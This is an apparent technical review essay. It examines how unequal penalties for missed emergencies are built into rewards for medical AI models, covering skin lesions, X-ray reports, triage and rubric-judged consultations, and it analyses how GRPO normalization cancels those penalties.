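An early medical experiment put the whole matrix into the reward. In *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer*, Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues (2023) first trained an ordinary image classifier on 10,015 close-up photographs of skin lesions. It chose among seven diagnoses: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma, a precancerous condition and four harmless ones, including moles. Three dermatologists then agreed on a table that gave a reward or penalty for each combination of true and chosen diagnosis. The scores depended on the type of cancer because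 missing melanoma, the deadliest of these diseases, does the most harm.

The researchers used this table to train a second, small network by Q-learning, a method in which a model learns to predict the reward for each possible action. The network received the first model's probabilities and a numerical summary of the image. During training, it usually picked the diagnosis with the highest predicted reward and sometimes picked one at random. The training procedure then adjusted the network's prediction toward the actual reward in the table.

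Suppose a right answer earns 1, calling a mole a melanoma earns −1, and calling a melanoma a mole earns −5. These scores are invented. For a lesion with a 30% chance of being melanoma and a 70% chance of being a mole, "mole" earns 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8 on average, and "melanoma" earns 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4. A network that predicts these averages correctly will answer "melanoma", as Elkan's rule requires.

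Barata and colleagues tested both models on 1,511 other images. The counts below follow from the percentages and error totals that they report.

| True diagnosis | Images | Correct, ordinary training | Correct, reward table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 171 | 105 (61.4%) | 136 (79.5%) |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 93 | 74 (79.6%) | 81 (87.1%) |
| The other five | 1,247 | 1,034 (82.9%) | 961 (77.1%) |
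| All | 1,511 | 1,213 (80.3%) | 1,178 (78.0%) |

With the reward table, the model recognized 38 more cancers but correctly diagnosed 73 fewer of the other lesions. Most of those 73 were probably moles, because moles made up 908 of the 1,247 other images and the model had previously mistaken most of the newly recognized melanomas for moles. The tradeoff is worthwhile if missing a cancer is more than about twice as bad as the average extra error.

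Barata and colleagues describe accuracy as maintained and report that average accuracy rose from 77.8% to 79.2%. However, the share of all images that the model got right fell by about two percentage points, so anyone choosing a model by that measure would have picked the less safe one. Both results can be true if the reported average gives each of the seven diagnoses equal weight.

The new model was also less certain of its answers. The researchers measured uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when a model puts all its probability on one diagnosis and rises as it spreads that probability over several. Median entropy rose from 0.30 to 1.46 bits for all images and from 1.13 to 1.81 bits for misdiagnosed ones. The researchers interpret the increase as less overconfidence. However, entropy rose more for all images than for misdiagnosed ones, so high entropy may now be a weaker warning that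 an answer is wrong.

### Dermatologists with and without the model

Barata and colleagues then asked 89 dermatologists to diagnose images online, first alone and then with the probabilities from one of the two models. The dermatologists also chose whether to dismiss each lesion, monitor it, treat it locally or cut it out.

| Result | No AI | Ordinary model | Reward-table model |
|---|---|---|---|
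| Correct diagnoses | 68.0% | 75.3% | 79.9% |
| Melanomas recognized | 62.4% | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Best management chosen | 57.4% | 61.7% | 65.3% |

The dermatologists' performance on the other diagnoses did not drop substantially. This is encouraging, because the errors of a cautious model do less damage if a doctor can overrule them. But each batch of ten images contained two melanomas and only three moles. For another test, the researchers used 7,375 lesions from high-risk patients in Vienna, of which only 55 were melanomas. A model that often suspects melanoma will look more helpful when a fifth of the lesions are melanomas than when fewer than one in a hundred are.

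### The reward table against a simple threshold

A simpler way to make a classifier cautious is to keep the ordinary model and act on lower probabilities of cancer. Barata and colleagues compared this method with reward training, using rewards and thresholds from ten experts. The two methods performed about equally well when the only choices were to remove a lesion or dismiss it. Following the unadjusted ordinary model would have led to the removal of 68.4% of melanomas, compared with 82.5% for the reward-trained model and 85.4% for the ordinary model with the experts' thresholds.

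Thresholds did better than the reward-trained model when local treatment was added as a third option. Of 307 cancerous or precancerous lesions, the unadjusted model mismanaged 21.8%, the reward-trained model 13.4% and the thresholds 5.2%.

The reward did better in the most complicated test, which used the Vienna patients. In this test, the model could also recommend monitoring a lesion, and it learned to maximize the total reward for each patient.

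| Method | Melanomas removed (of 55) | Patients losing more than three harmless lesions (of 524) |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable diagnosis | 5 | 2 |
| Experts' median threshold | 14 | 13 |
| Experts' lowest threshold | 27 | 98 |
| Reward table | 34 | 23 |

The reward-trained model would also have monitored 11 more melanomas, along with 3,045 harmless lesions. Monitoring is a reasonable choice for these early, slow-growing melanomas, though it takes up many appointments. The comparison with the thresholds somewhat favors the reward-trained model, because the researchers trained it on other patients from the same Vienna set and it could compare each lesion with the patient's other lesions. The ordinary model had neither advantage, so part of the gain may have come from better information.

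These results don't show that a reward is generally better than a threshold, and Barata and colleagues don't claim that it is. They point out that a designer can change a threshold without retraining the model. They also report that changing the original reward table made little difference or made results worse, so fine adjustments to its entries may not have the effects the designer expects.

### Severity weights in radiology reports

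A diagnosis table grows quickly when findings can occur together. For 14 possible findings on a chest X-ray, a full table would need more than 16,000 rows, one for each combination. A simpler approach gives each condition a weight and adds up the scores. Du, Yang and Li (2025) did this in *RadHiera* for the "impression", the short conclusion of a radiology report. They trained a small model that reads images and writes reports, using GRPO with four sampled reports per case.

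A separate program lists the conditions mentioned in the generated impression and in the reference impression. The reward rises by a condition's weight for a correct mention and falls by the same weight for a miss or a false alarm. Dangerous conditions, such as a collapsed lung, have larger weights.

The penalties for a miss and a false alarm are equal, but a miss counts for more because it also forfeits the bonus for a correct mention. With a weight of *w*, if the lung has collapsed, mentioning the collapse adds *w* and omitting it subtracts *w*, a difference of 2*w*. If it hasn't, mentioning a collapse subtracts *w* and omitting it changes nothing, a difference of *w*. The cost ratio is therefore 2, and this part of the reward favours mentioning a condition once its probability exceeds 1/3.

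That threshold is the same for every condition, because *w* cancels out. If a collapsed lung has a 20% probability, the model scores better by leaving it out, however large its weight. The weight affects how much a collapsed lung counts compared with other findings in the same report, so it may encourage the model to recognize one more accurately. To make the model mention it at lower probabilities, the designer would have to penalize a miss more than a false alarm.

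Another part of the reward could discourage warnings. The model earns an extra point if every condition in the impression also appears in the "findings", the descriptive part of the report. This discourages unsupported diagnoses, but an impression that names no condition also earns the point.

Du and colleagues tested each part by leaving it out. The table shows F1 scores on MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest X-rays.

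| Training | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 0.332 |
| GRPO with general quality reward | 0.368 |
| General and consistency rewards | 0.368 |
| General and severity rewards | 0.359 |
| All three rewards | 0.394 |

The severity reward raised the score from 0.368 to 0.394 when the consistency reward was also present, but lowered it slightly otherwise, so its benefit seems to depend on the combination. The higher score means that the reports matched the references better overall. It doesn't separate misses from false alarms or dangerous conditions from minor ones, so we can't tell from it whether the model overlooked fewer collapsed lungs.

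### A penalty for each level missed

Urgency levels have an order, so a formula can replace the table. *CRS-Triage* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the five levels of American emergency departments, where level 1 is the most urgent. The penalty is the difference between the model's level and the recorded level, multiplied by λ_under if the model's level is less urgent and by λ_over if it is more urgent.

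Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of belonging in level 2, a 50% chance of level 3 and a 30% chance of level 4. With λ_over set to 1, the average penalties are:

| Level chosen | λ_under = 3 | λ_under = 4 | λ_under = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 4.5 |

For example, for level 3 and λ_under = 3, the calculation is 0.2 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.9. Level 3 is best when λ_under is 3, level 2 is best when it is 5, and the two are equal at 4.

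The switch happens at a ratio of 4 because the referral threshold there is 1/5, equal to the patient's chance of belonging in level 2 or above. The same threshold applies at all four boundaries between levels because each extra level missed adds the same penalty.

This simple formula does not account for some boundaries mattering more than others. According to ACEP Now, nurses separate levels 3, 4 and 5 mainly by how many resources they expect a patient to need, with little regard to the risk of a bad outcome. Mistaking level 3 for level 4 may therefore endanger few patients, but the formula penalizes it as much as mistaking level 1 for level 2. A designer could fix this by setting a separate λ_under for each boundary.

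Qiang and colleagues trained their model without reinforcement learning. The model assigns a probability to each urgency level, and training reduces the average penalty under those probabilities. A reinforcement learning algorithm would estimate the same average by sampling levels and scoring them. Training on this penalty alone would push all the probability onto the level with the lowest expected penalty, even if the model was unsure. The full training objective also includes a standard term for predicting the recorded level, and the finished model was fairly well calibrated.

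The researchers trained the model on records from MIMIC-IV-ED, a public dataset of 418,100 emergency visits. The model received vital signs, basic facts about the patient and the main complaint. The researchers then varied the ratio of λ_under to λ_over.

| Ratio | Under-triaged | Over-triaged | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 12.6% | 25.6% |
| 2 | 10.8% | 14.1% | 24.9% |
| 3 | 9.6% | 15.1% | 24.7% |
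| 5 | 8.0% | 18.5% | 26.5% |

Under-triage fell steadily as the ratio rose. Up to a ratio of 3, the model didn't make more errors in total. The pattern was the same in a second hospital dataset, which makes this some of the clearest evidence that a larger penalty for under-triage reduces it, at least in supervised training.

Qiang and colleagues chose a ratio of 3 as a practical compromise. Their figures suggest that someone who considers under-triage three times as bad as over-triage should have trained with 5. If every error is one level, the penalty per 100 visits is 3 × 9.6 + 15.1 = 43.9 for the model trained with 3, and 3 × 8.0 + 18.5 = 42.5 for the model trained with 5. The trained models were apparently less cautious than their stated ratios, perhaps because the penalty was only one of several terms in the training objective. Errors of more than one level could change this result,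 but the comparison is still a reason to measure a model's errors after training instead of assuming that they reflect the ratio in the formula.

### Clinicians' choices as the reward

Designers can avoid choosing penalties by rewarding a model for agreeing with clinicians. Buchard, Bouvier and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Medical Triage from Clinicians Using Deep Q-Learning*, tried this at Babylon Health, a British company that offered online consultations. They collected 1,374 short cases and asked doctors, usually three or four per case, to label each one red for immediate attention, yellow for attention within the next few hours, green for a non-urgent appointment or blue for self-care.

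The reward for a colour was the share of doctors who chose it, divided by the share for the most popular colour. If three doctors say green and one says red, the reward is 1 for green, 1/3 for red, and 0 for yellow and blue. The model received the reward for every colour at each step, including those it hadn't picked, so the triage part of the training was close to supervised learning.

Buchard and colleagues tried rewards that balanced safety against appropriate use of care, and found that copying the doctors worked better. They give no figures for those attempts, so it is hard to tell whether unequal rewards do worse in general or only in the versions they tried.

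The model learned whatever caution the doctors showed, but the reward added none. In the example above, green earns the most even though a quarter of the doctors saw a life-threatening emergency, and yellow, the compromise between the two opinions, earns nothing. If the doctors' votes are treated as probabilities, a penalty for each level of error would favour red as soon as under-triage counted more than three times as much as over-triage.

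On 126 new cases, 93% of the model's decisions were safe, meaning at least as urgent as the least urgent doctor's choice. Doctors judged against their colleagues also scored 93%. Across repeated splits of the cases into different training and test sets, the model averaged 90%. This measure is lenient because one doctor's low-urgency choice lowers the standard for the whole case. A model that picked green every time would have scored 75%.

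### Adding emergency recall to the score

Another approach keeps accuracy as the main score and adds a bonus for catching emergencies. In *LLM-Guided Evolution for Medical Decision Pipelines*, Sviridov, Oskin and colleagues (2026) left a language model's weights unchanged and searched for better programs to run it. A program might contain a prompt, a voting rule or a check on vital signs. The language model repeatedly rewrote the programs, and the search kept those that scored well. The score serves the same purpose as a reward, although the method isn't reinforcement learning.

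The score for their first task was 0.85 × accuracy + 0.15 × emergency recall (also called sensitivity). The cases were 45 published vignettes, a third of them emergencies. Each correct emergency adds 0.85/45 + 0.15/15, or about 0.029, and each correct non-emergency adds about 0.019. Missing an emergency therefore lowers the score only about 1.5 times as much as another error. This ratio depends on the mix of cases. If emergencies were 5% of the total, it would be about 4.5.

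Although this extra weight was small, recall rose from 60% to 97%. Accuracy also rose, from 77% to 87%, so the best program would have scored higher even without the bonus. The five best programs rank in the same order by accuracy as by the full score. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the bonus caused the improvement.

The search used the same 45 vignettes to choose the programs and to report the main results. On 48 other vignettes, the best program caught every emergency but was only 75% accurate, because it over-triaged many milder cases.

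A second experiment used real emergency records. Programs earned 0.90 points for choosing the exact urgency level, 0.25 for choosing the next more urgent level, and nothing for under-triaging a patient. Under-triage therefore lost a program about 1.4 times as many points as over-triage by one level. Programs also earned a bonus for recognizing level 1 patients.

On 2,000 new records, the best evolved program under-triaged 21.6% of patients, compared with 29.2% for the best hand-written program by the same score. A more cautious evolved program under-triaged 15.8% and recognized 80% of level 1 patients, but it classified every case as an emergency when Sviridov and colleagues ran it on the vignettes. One of its rules treated a missing blood pressure as zero, so patients without a reading were classified as critical. The rule had done little damage on hospital records because the reading was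 usually present. The researchers had excluded programs with very low accuracy during the search on the vignettes, but such a check cannot catch a fault that appears only when the data change.

### When the recorded level is wrong

These penalties depend on knowing the correct level, and the level in a hospital record is often a nurse's quick judgment. *Evaluation of the Emergency Severity Index in US Emergency Departments* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) checked such judgments against the records of 5.3 million visits to 21 hospitals. Kaiser Permanente's *Widely used triage method overestimates severity* reports that the study found nurses' levels were too low in 3% of visits and too high in about 25%.

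The errors are more common in children. *Emergency Severity Index Version 4 and Triage of Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* (2024) used a similar method, and MDedge's *How Common Is Pediatric Emergency Mistriage?* reports that only 34.1% of more than a million visits had the right urgency level. The level was too high in 58.5% and too low in 7.4%.

Penalizing under-triage more than over-triage magnifies the effect of labels that are too urgent. Suppose a group of similar patients all belong in level 3, but nurses put a quarter of them in level 2. If both errors carry the same penalty, a model does best by answering level 3. If the penalty for under-triage is three times as large, the average penalty is 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 for answering level 3 and 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 for answering level 2. At any higher ratio, the model learns to over-triage the whole group. The larger penalty was meant to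 make the model cautious when a patient's condition is uncertain, but here the only uncertainty is about which level the nurse recorded.

The same effect can correct labels that are too low. Suppose some heart attacks cause unusual symptoms, and nurses put only 20% of these patients in level 2, where they belong, and the rest in level 3. At a ratio above 4, the model learns to put all of them in level 2, because the minority of correct labels outweighs the others. At a ratio of 10, nurses would need to recognize just over 9% of them. But if nurses recognize none, the model gets no penalty for level 3 and a penalty of λ_over for level 2, the right answer. Raising λ_under can't help, because it is never applied to these patients.

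The low overall rate of under-triage doesn't rule out such groups. The emergency medicine residents' association EMRA stresses that the American system is poor at identifying critically ill patients. These patients make up a small share of visits, so nurses can miss many of them and still under-triage only 3% of all patients.

Better labels can reduce both problems. In the skin cancer study, a laboratory examination of tissue settled the diagnosis for 786 of the 1,511 test images, and more than 18 months of follow-up did so for another 458. Triage has no comparable test, so researchers would have to work backwards from what happened to the patient, as Sax and colleagues did. But outcomes can be misleading. If fast treatment stops a heart attack before it does much damage, a label based only on how sick the patient became could count the urgent level as over-triage. Training on that label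 would penalize the model for a correct decision.

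## How the training algorithm can cancel a larger penalty

Even a well-chosen penalty and correct labels may not make a model more cautious, because GRPO rescales the scores before using them. If a model can only refer a patient or reassure them, this rescaling can make a penalty of 100 for a missed emergency have the same effect as a penalty of 1. The clearest successes with unequal penalties came from methods without this rescaling: Barata and colleagues' skin cancer model and Qiang and colleagues' triage model.

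### The GRPO advantage

In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, every sampled answer gets an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures the spread of the scores in the group. The further an answer's advantage is above or below zero, the more strongly training pushes the model toward or away from it.

Suppose a patient has a true emergency. Referring scores 0, reassuring scores −C, and a share q of the sampled answers refer. The group mean is −C(1 − q), so a referral scores C(1 − q) above the mean. The standard deviation is C√(q(1 − q)). The advantage of referring is therefore

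C(1 − q) / (C√(q(1 − q))) = √((1 − q) / q).

C has cancelled out. The table shows the result when two of eight answers recommend referral, with and without division by the standard deviation. The penalty for a needless referral is 1.

| Case | Referring, GRPO | Reassuring, GRPO | Referring, no division | Reassuring, no division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, C = 1 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
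| Emergency, C = 10 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 7.5 | −2.5 |
| No emergency | −1.73 | 0.58 | −0.75 | 0.25 |

Under GRPO, the first two rows have identical advantages, and the third is their mirror image. Without the division by the group's standard deviation, the emergency with the larger penalty produces a gradient ten times as large as the one with the smaller penalty.

### Patients the model cannot tell apart

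The cancellation does little harm if the model can identify which patients have an emergency, because the right answer still gets a higher advantage for each patient. It matters when the same history fits both an emergency and a harmless illness, because the model then has to give all these patients the same odds of referral.

Training changes those odds through their logarithm. Each sampled referral moves the log-odds by its advantage times (1 − q), and each sampled reassurance moves them by its advantage times −q. For an emergency, the average over the group is

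q(1 − q) × (advantage of referring − advantage of reassuring) = √(q(1 − q)).

For a patient without an emergency, the update has the same size and the opposite sign. If a share p of the patients have an emergency, the average update is

p√(q(1 − q)) − (1 − p)√(q(1 − q)) = (2p − 1)√(q(1 − q)).

This average update is positive only when p is above one half, so the model learns to refer these patients only if most of them have an emergency, whatever the value of C. Without the division, the average update is q(1 − q) × (pC − (1 − p)), which is positive when p is above the intended referral threshold of 1 / (1 + C).

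In the headache example, 30 of 1,000 patients have a bleed in the brain. Under GRPO, each patient's group pushes the model equally hard, 30 toward hospital and 970 toward home, so the model learns to send everyone home. Without the division and with C at 100, the 30 groups together push about three times as hard as the other 970, and the model learns to refer patients to hospital.

The derivation assumes two actions, a fixed reward for each action in a given case, and large groups. It leaves out GRPO's limits on step size and its penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model. The threshold does not depend on group size. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that if k of G answers are right, the size of the update is proportional to √(k(G − k)) / G. This depends only on how the answers split, so emergencies and harmless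 cases still produce updates of the same average size in small groups.

### Which differences survive

The division removes differences in scale between cases but preserves the relative distances between scores within one group. Gabriel and Olawuyi's penalties for an emergency are 0 for "refer now", 8 for "refer today" and 20 for "treat here". If two of eight answers say "now", four say "today" and two say "here", their advantages are 1.26, 0.14 and −1.54. The worst answer, "here", gets the strongest push downward, and "today" gets a slight push upward because it is better than the group's average.

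Multiplying all three penalties by ten would leave these advantages unchanged. Doubling only the penalty for "treat here" changes them to 0.91, 0.39 and −1.69. Training now pushes the model harder away from the worst error, but it also pushes the model more toward "today" and less toward "now". *TIAR* (2026), which trains models to abstain from questions they cannot answer, calls this a coupling problem. All the answers share one mean and one standard deviation, so changing one reward changes every advantage.

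A large penalty can still outweigh other parts of the reward. Suppose an answer earns 1 point for good formatting. If missing an emergency subtracts 1 point, a badly formatted referral and a well-formatted reassurance both score 0. If it subtracts 10, every referral scores higher than every reassurance. But in a group that contains each of the four combinations of advice and formatting once, the larger penalty reduces the advantage from good formatting from 1.41 to 0.20, so the model learns the format more slowly.

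The severity weights that Du and colleagues gave to X-ray findings can still affect training in the same way, because one report may contain several findings. But if the sampled reports differ only in whether they mention a collapsed lung, the weight of that finding cancels out.

When a model may decline to answer, the training algorithm can either preserve or cancel the effect of a larger penalty. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a rule that gives 1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A group of responses to the same question can contain both right and wrong answers, so the size of λ can still affect training. But when answers become so rare that a group contains at most one, that answer's advantage depends only on whether it is right. With λ at 4.5, the model should answer when it is at least 82%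 likely to be right, but in the analysis it learns to answer above 50%.

The division can also enlarge a penalty that was meant to be small. *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) trained search agents with a similar rule and λ at 0.1, which should make a model answer when it has more than a 9% chance of being right. With the division, the agents abstained on 61–79% of answerable questions within 50 training steps. In groups with no right answers, the small penalty had the same effect as a large one. Without the division, changing λ gave steady control over how often the agents abstained.

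### When every answer misses the emergency

If all the answers in a group reassure a patient who has an emergency, they all score −C. Each score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the case. Raising C doesn't help, and neither does dropping the division.

The emergencies that the model handles worst are the most likely to be missed by every answer in a group, which leaves no training signal. If the model refers patients with a certain kind of heart attack in 1% of its answers, every answer misses it in 92% of groups of eight and 53% of groups of 64. Using one model's success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick estimated that 44% of groups of eight answers and 17% of groups of 64 would give no signal.

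All-or-nothing scoring makes the problem worse. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) compared ways of scoring 6,000 answers to heart questions, in groups of six. Only 21 answers would have passed a strict pass-or-fail test, so at least 979 of the 1,000 groups would have contained no pass. Partial credit gave points to 62% of answers. In triage, a penalty that grows with each level missed has a similar benefit. If three answers advise an appointment this week and five advise rest, the model can at least learn to prefer the appointment.

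Another remedy is to teach the missing behavior before reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues trained their agents on worked examples first, because an algorithm can't reinforce an answer that the model never samples. But worked examples may not be enough. Murphy and Saenz found that reinforcement learning failed to close a gap on high-risk cases.

DAPO discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong and samples others in their place. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, it learned fastest but needed 3.5 times as many samples. It doesn't help with emergencies that the model always misses, because it discards those groups. It also doesn't restore the ratio between the penalties, because it still divides by the standard deviation in the groups that remain.

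### Dropping the division

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed a version called Dr. GRPO that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They focused on mathematics, where the division gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. They also removed a separate adjustment for answer length. For triage, dropping the division restores the intended threshold under the assumptions above.

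Removing the division slows learning on rare behaviors. If the model refers an emergency 1% of the time, the average update is about 0.1 with the division and 0.0099 × C without it, so C has to be about 10 to make up the difference. In Bay and Yearick's simulation of 6,000 problems with right-or-wrong scores, the success rate on the hardest quarter reached 99% with the division and 88% without it.

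A very large C creates a different problem, because a few cases dominate training. With 3% emergencies and C at 100, the emergencies supply about three-quarters of the total push, so a handful of wrongly labeled cases could have a large effect.

Experiments outside medicine disagree about whether dropping the division helps:

| Experiment | Task | Result without the division |
|---|---|---|
| *GDPO* | Using software tools, with scores for correctness and format | Accuracy 29% instead of 30%; correct format 0% instead of 76% |
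| *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* | School mathematics | Accuracy 53–54% instead of 53% |
| *AlphaBet* | Forecasting events | Better probabilities, similar accuracy |

The first result, from *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), is an average over five runs of a small model, and it is a serious warning for rewards with several parts. The mathematics result, from *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026), is within the variation between runs. It also comes from Dr. GRPO, which changes the length adjustment as well.

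The forecasting experiment comes closest to the problem of unequal penalties. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained a model to state probabilities and scored them with rules that reward honest estimates. With the division, the model's probabilities became too extreme, although it ranked the outcomes about as well as it did without the division. This fits the derivation, in which the division leaves the right answer in each case unchanged but distorts how much weight each case gets relative to the others.

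### Dividing by the spread of a whole batch

A batch is the set of cases used in one training step. Liu, Chen and colleagues note that reinforcement learning usually rescales scores over the whole batch instead of one question at a time. All cases in a batch then share the same divisor, so a missed emergency still counts C times as much as a needless referral in the same batch.

But the divisor changes from batch to batch, which matters when emergencies are rare. Suppose each batch has 32 cases, as in Hou's runs, 3% of the patients have a bleed, and C is 100. About 38% of batches contain no bleed, so every case in them pushes the model toward sending patients home. A single bleed makes the standard deviation about 18 times as large, which weakens every push in its batch. As a result, the average update pushes the model toward sending these patients home, even though their 3% risk is above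 the intended threshold of 1%. With 128 cases per batch, the average update pushes it toward sending them to hospital, as intended.

Evidence on how well batch scaling works is mixed. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trained models to recommend products, with fractional scores based on how many people had named each item. Dividing by each group's spread could give an item that one of 40 people had named the same advantage as an item that all 40 had named. Training one model this way eventually broke down, while batch scaling kept improving the results. But in another model, with an added control on length, dividing by each group's spread worked better.

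### Changing the mix of cases

A designer can also keep GRPO as it is and sample emergencies more often. Since every mixed group contributes about equally to the update, sampling each emergency C times as often multiplies the emergencies' total contribution by C. This restores the threshold of 1 / (1 + C) for two actions, but with three or more levels of urgency there may be no sampling mix that matches all the penalties.

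Repeating a few emergencies may lead the model to memorize them, so new cases would be better than copies. Multiplying the advantages by C after the division has the same average effect without the extra sampling. Neither method helps with an emergency that every answer misses.

### Normalizing each part of the reward separately

GDPO, the method that Liu, Dong and colleagues propose, first divides each part of the reward by that part's standard deviation within the group. It then applies the designer's weights, adds the parts together and rescales the totals over the batch. Because GDPO applies the weights after the division, the division can't cancel them.

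For triage, this would preserve the penalty ratio only if missed emergencies and needless referrals were separate parts of the reward. Only the missed-emergency part varies within a group for an emergency, and only the needless-referral part varies within a group for a harmless illness, so the weight of the part that varies would set the size of the update. With weights of 10 and 1, the referral threshold would be 1/11, apart from the batch effect described above. If a single "safety" score contained both penalties, their ratio would cancel as before.

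Liu, Dong and colleagues did not test unequal penalties of this kind. They improved on GRPO in the tool task, raising accuracy from 30% to 33% and correct format from 76% to 81%. In their mathematics experiments, cutting the weight of a reward for short answers from 1 to 0.5 barely changed how often answers were too long, apparently because brevity was much easier to learn than correctness.

Giving the brevity reward only to correct answers raised GDPO's accuracy on a hard mathematics test from 53% to 58%, but it also raised the share of answers that were too long from 0.2% to 12%. A designer of medical AI could similarly withhold points for style from any answer that misses an emergency.

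*When Should a VLM Look?* (2026) uses a simpler separation. It trains a model that can inspect part of an image again, with a penalty for doing so. It divides the answer score by the group's standard deviation but only subtracts the mean from the penalty, so the penalty stays at the level the designer set. A triage reward could treat the penalties for missed emergencies and needless referrals the same way and leave the rest of GRPO unchanged.

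### Experiments with unequal error costs

No published experiment appears to have trained a medical triage model on the same unequal penalties with and without the division. The closest example is *AdsWorldEngine* (Zuo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model to decide whether a conversation should include an advertisement. A right decision scored 1, an unwanted advertisement −2 and a missed opportunity −1. An unwanted advertisement therefore scored 3 points below a right decision and a missed opportunity 2 points below, so the model should show an advertisement only when it is at least 60% likely to be welcome.

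Zuo and colleagues showed that GRPO's division would cancel this difference, so they removed the division. Compared with a prompted GPT-5, their trained model showed 39% fewer unwanted advertisements and caught as many real opportunities. But supervised training alone had cut unwanted advertisements by 75%, while missing 17% of the opportunities that GPT-5 caught. The reinforcement learning step therefore made this model less cautious. In a second model, which judged whether an advertisement was relevant, the same step reduced false alarms. Zuo and colleagues did not train either model with the division, so their results don't show how much removing it contributed.

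Unequal rewards have also changed behavior when one group can contain several kinds of error. *Regulating Anatomy-Aware Rewards via Trajectory-Integral Feedback for Volumetric Computed Tomography Analysis* (2026) trained a model to write reports on CT scans with a variant of GRPO. Increasing the weight on one part of the reward reduced false positives, and increasing it on another reduced false negatives. Two reports on the same scan can contain different mixtures of these errors, so comparing reports within a group can preserve the relative sizes of the penalties.

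*Abstain-R1* (2026) varied the penalty for refusing a question that has an answer. Without a penalty, the model refused far too often. A penalty of 1 led to fewer false refusals and more correct answers than a penalty of 0.5. This penalty also applies within a group, because it lowers the score of a refusal relative to other answers to the same question.

Researchers could test this directly for triage by training copies of one model with penalties of 1, 10 and 100 for a missed emergency, each with and without the division. The training cases would need to include patients whose histories don't reveal whether they have an emergency. If the derivation holds for real models, the three copies trained with the division should end up with about the same referral threshold, while the other three should be more cautious the larger their penalty.

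## Penalties for missed danger signs in simulated consultations

The penalties discussed so far mostly apply to a single decision, such as an urgency level, which a program can compare with a reference. In a consultation, a model can also make a dangerous error by not asking a question or leaving out a warning. Developers score these errors with a rubric, a list of criteria that a second language model, the judge, checks against the conversation. The points for each criterion determine how large the penalty for a missed emergency is relative to the penalty for a needless referral, even if nobody has calculated the ratio.

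### Points for advising emergency care

Much of this work builds on HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots that OpenAI released in 2025. In *RubricsTree*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report that hundreds of physicians wrote more than 48,000 criteria for about 5,000 conversations, or about ten each. A criterion has positive points if it describes something a good answer should contain and negative points if it describes a fault.

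In one of these conversations, a user who gave birth a month ago reports severe mood swings every day. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025) lists two of the scoring criteria. An answer earns 10 points if it advises the user to contact emergency services in certain circumstances and loses 10 if it doesn't, a 20-point difference. A small general-purpose model gave sympathetic reassurance but left out this advice. A version trained with rubric rewards kept the supportive tone and added the advice.

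Penalties for missed danger signs imply a referral threshold only if needless referrals lose points too. The threshold also depends on how scores are scaled. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that HealthBench divides the points an answer earns by all the positive points available in that conversation. Suppose a missed emergency loses 20 points and sending a user with a harmless complaint to hospital loses 5. The ratio of these raw penalties is 4, which would put the referral threshold at 20%. If the emergency rubric offers 40 positive points and the harmless one offers 15, the miss lowers the score by 20/40 = 0.5 and the needless referral by 5/15 = 0.33. The ratio is then only 1.5, and the threshold rises to 40%.

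Some criteria penalize a missing warning but not excessive caution. *OPD Before RL* (2026) prints part of the rubric for a user whose neck hurts from leaning over a phone and who is fairly sure it isn't an emergency. An answer earns 9 points for advice on posture and relieving the strain, and 6 for suggesting less texting and more calls. It loses 5 for not advising the user to seek help if numbness develops or other symptoms worsen. If these were the only criteria, an answer with all the practical advice would score 15/15 with the warning and 10/15 without it, and it would lose no points for also sending the user to hospital.

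### Weights that ignore danger

Other rubrics don't weight criteria by harm. *ConRub-Med* (2026), which trains models to answer open-ended medical questions, uses only positive criteria and weights them equally, so omitting an emergency warning lowers the score as much as omitting any other item.

Zhang and colleagues' *RubricsTree* derives the weights from how its criteria are organized. An expert panel reviewed 4,000 questions from users of a health assistant and arranged more than 100 yes-or-no criteria in a tree. Each branch divides its weight equally among the branches below it, so a criterion counts for less when the branch above it is divided more ways.

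In a hypothetical example, two topics have equal weight. One has five criteria, including "advises emergency care", and the other has two, including "uses plain language". The emergency criterion gets a fifth of its topic's weight and the language criterion gets half, so failing to use plain language lowers the score two and a half times as much as failing to advise emergency care.

A language model also selects which criteria apply to each question. If it omits the emergency criterion, the reward includes no penalty for missing the emergency. Zhang and colleagues lower the threshold for selecting criteria in emergencies, but acknowledge that the system may still miss rare safety criteria.

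They used the rubric as a GRPO reward for three small Qwen models, whose scores on part of HealthBench rose by between 40% and 67% relative to their starting points. These are overall scores, so the gains could have come from better explanations as easily as from catching more emergencies.

### Patients who hide their symptoms

In *ResidencyRL*, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) at Google built penalties for missed danger signs into the reward for a whole consultation. They used GRPO to train Gemini 3.5 Flash on simulated patients, which another copy of the model played from a script. The model in training asked questions, then submitted a diagnosis, an urgency level, a management plan and clinical notes. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged the result with access to the script.

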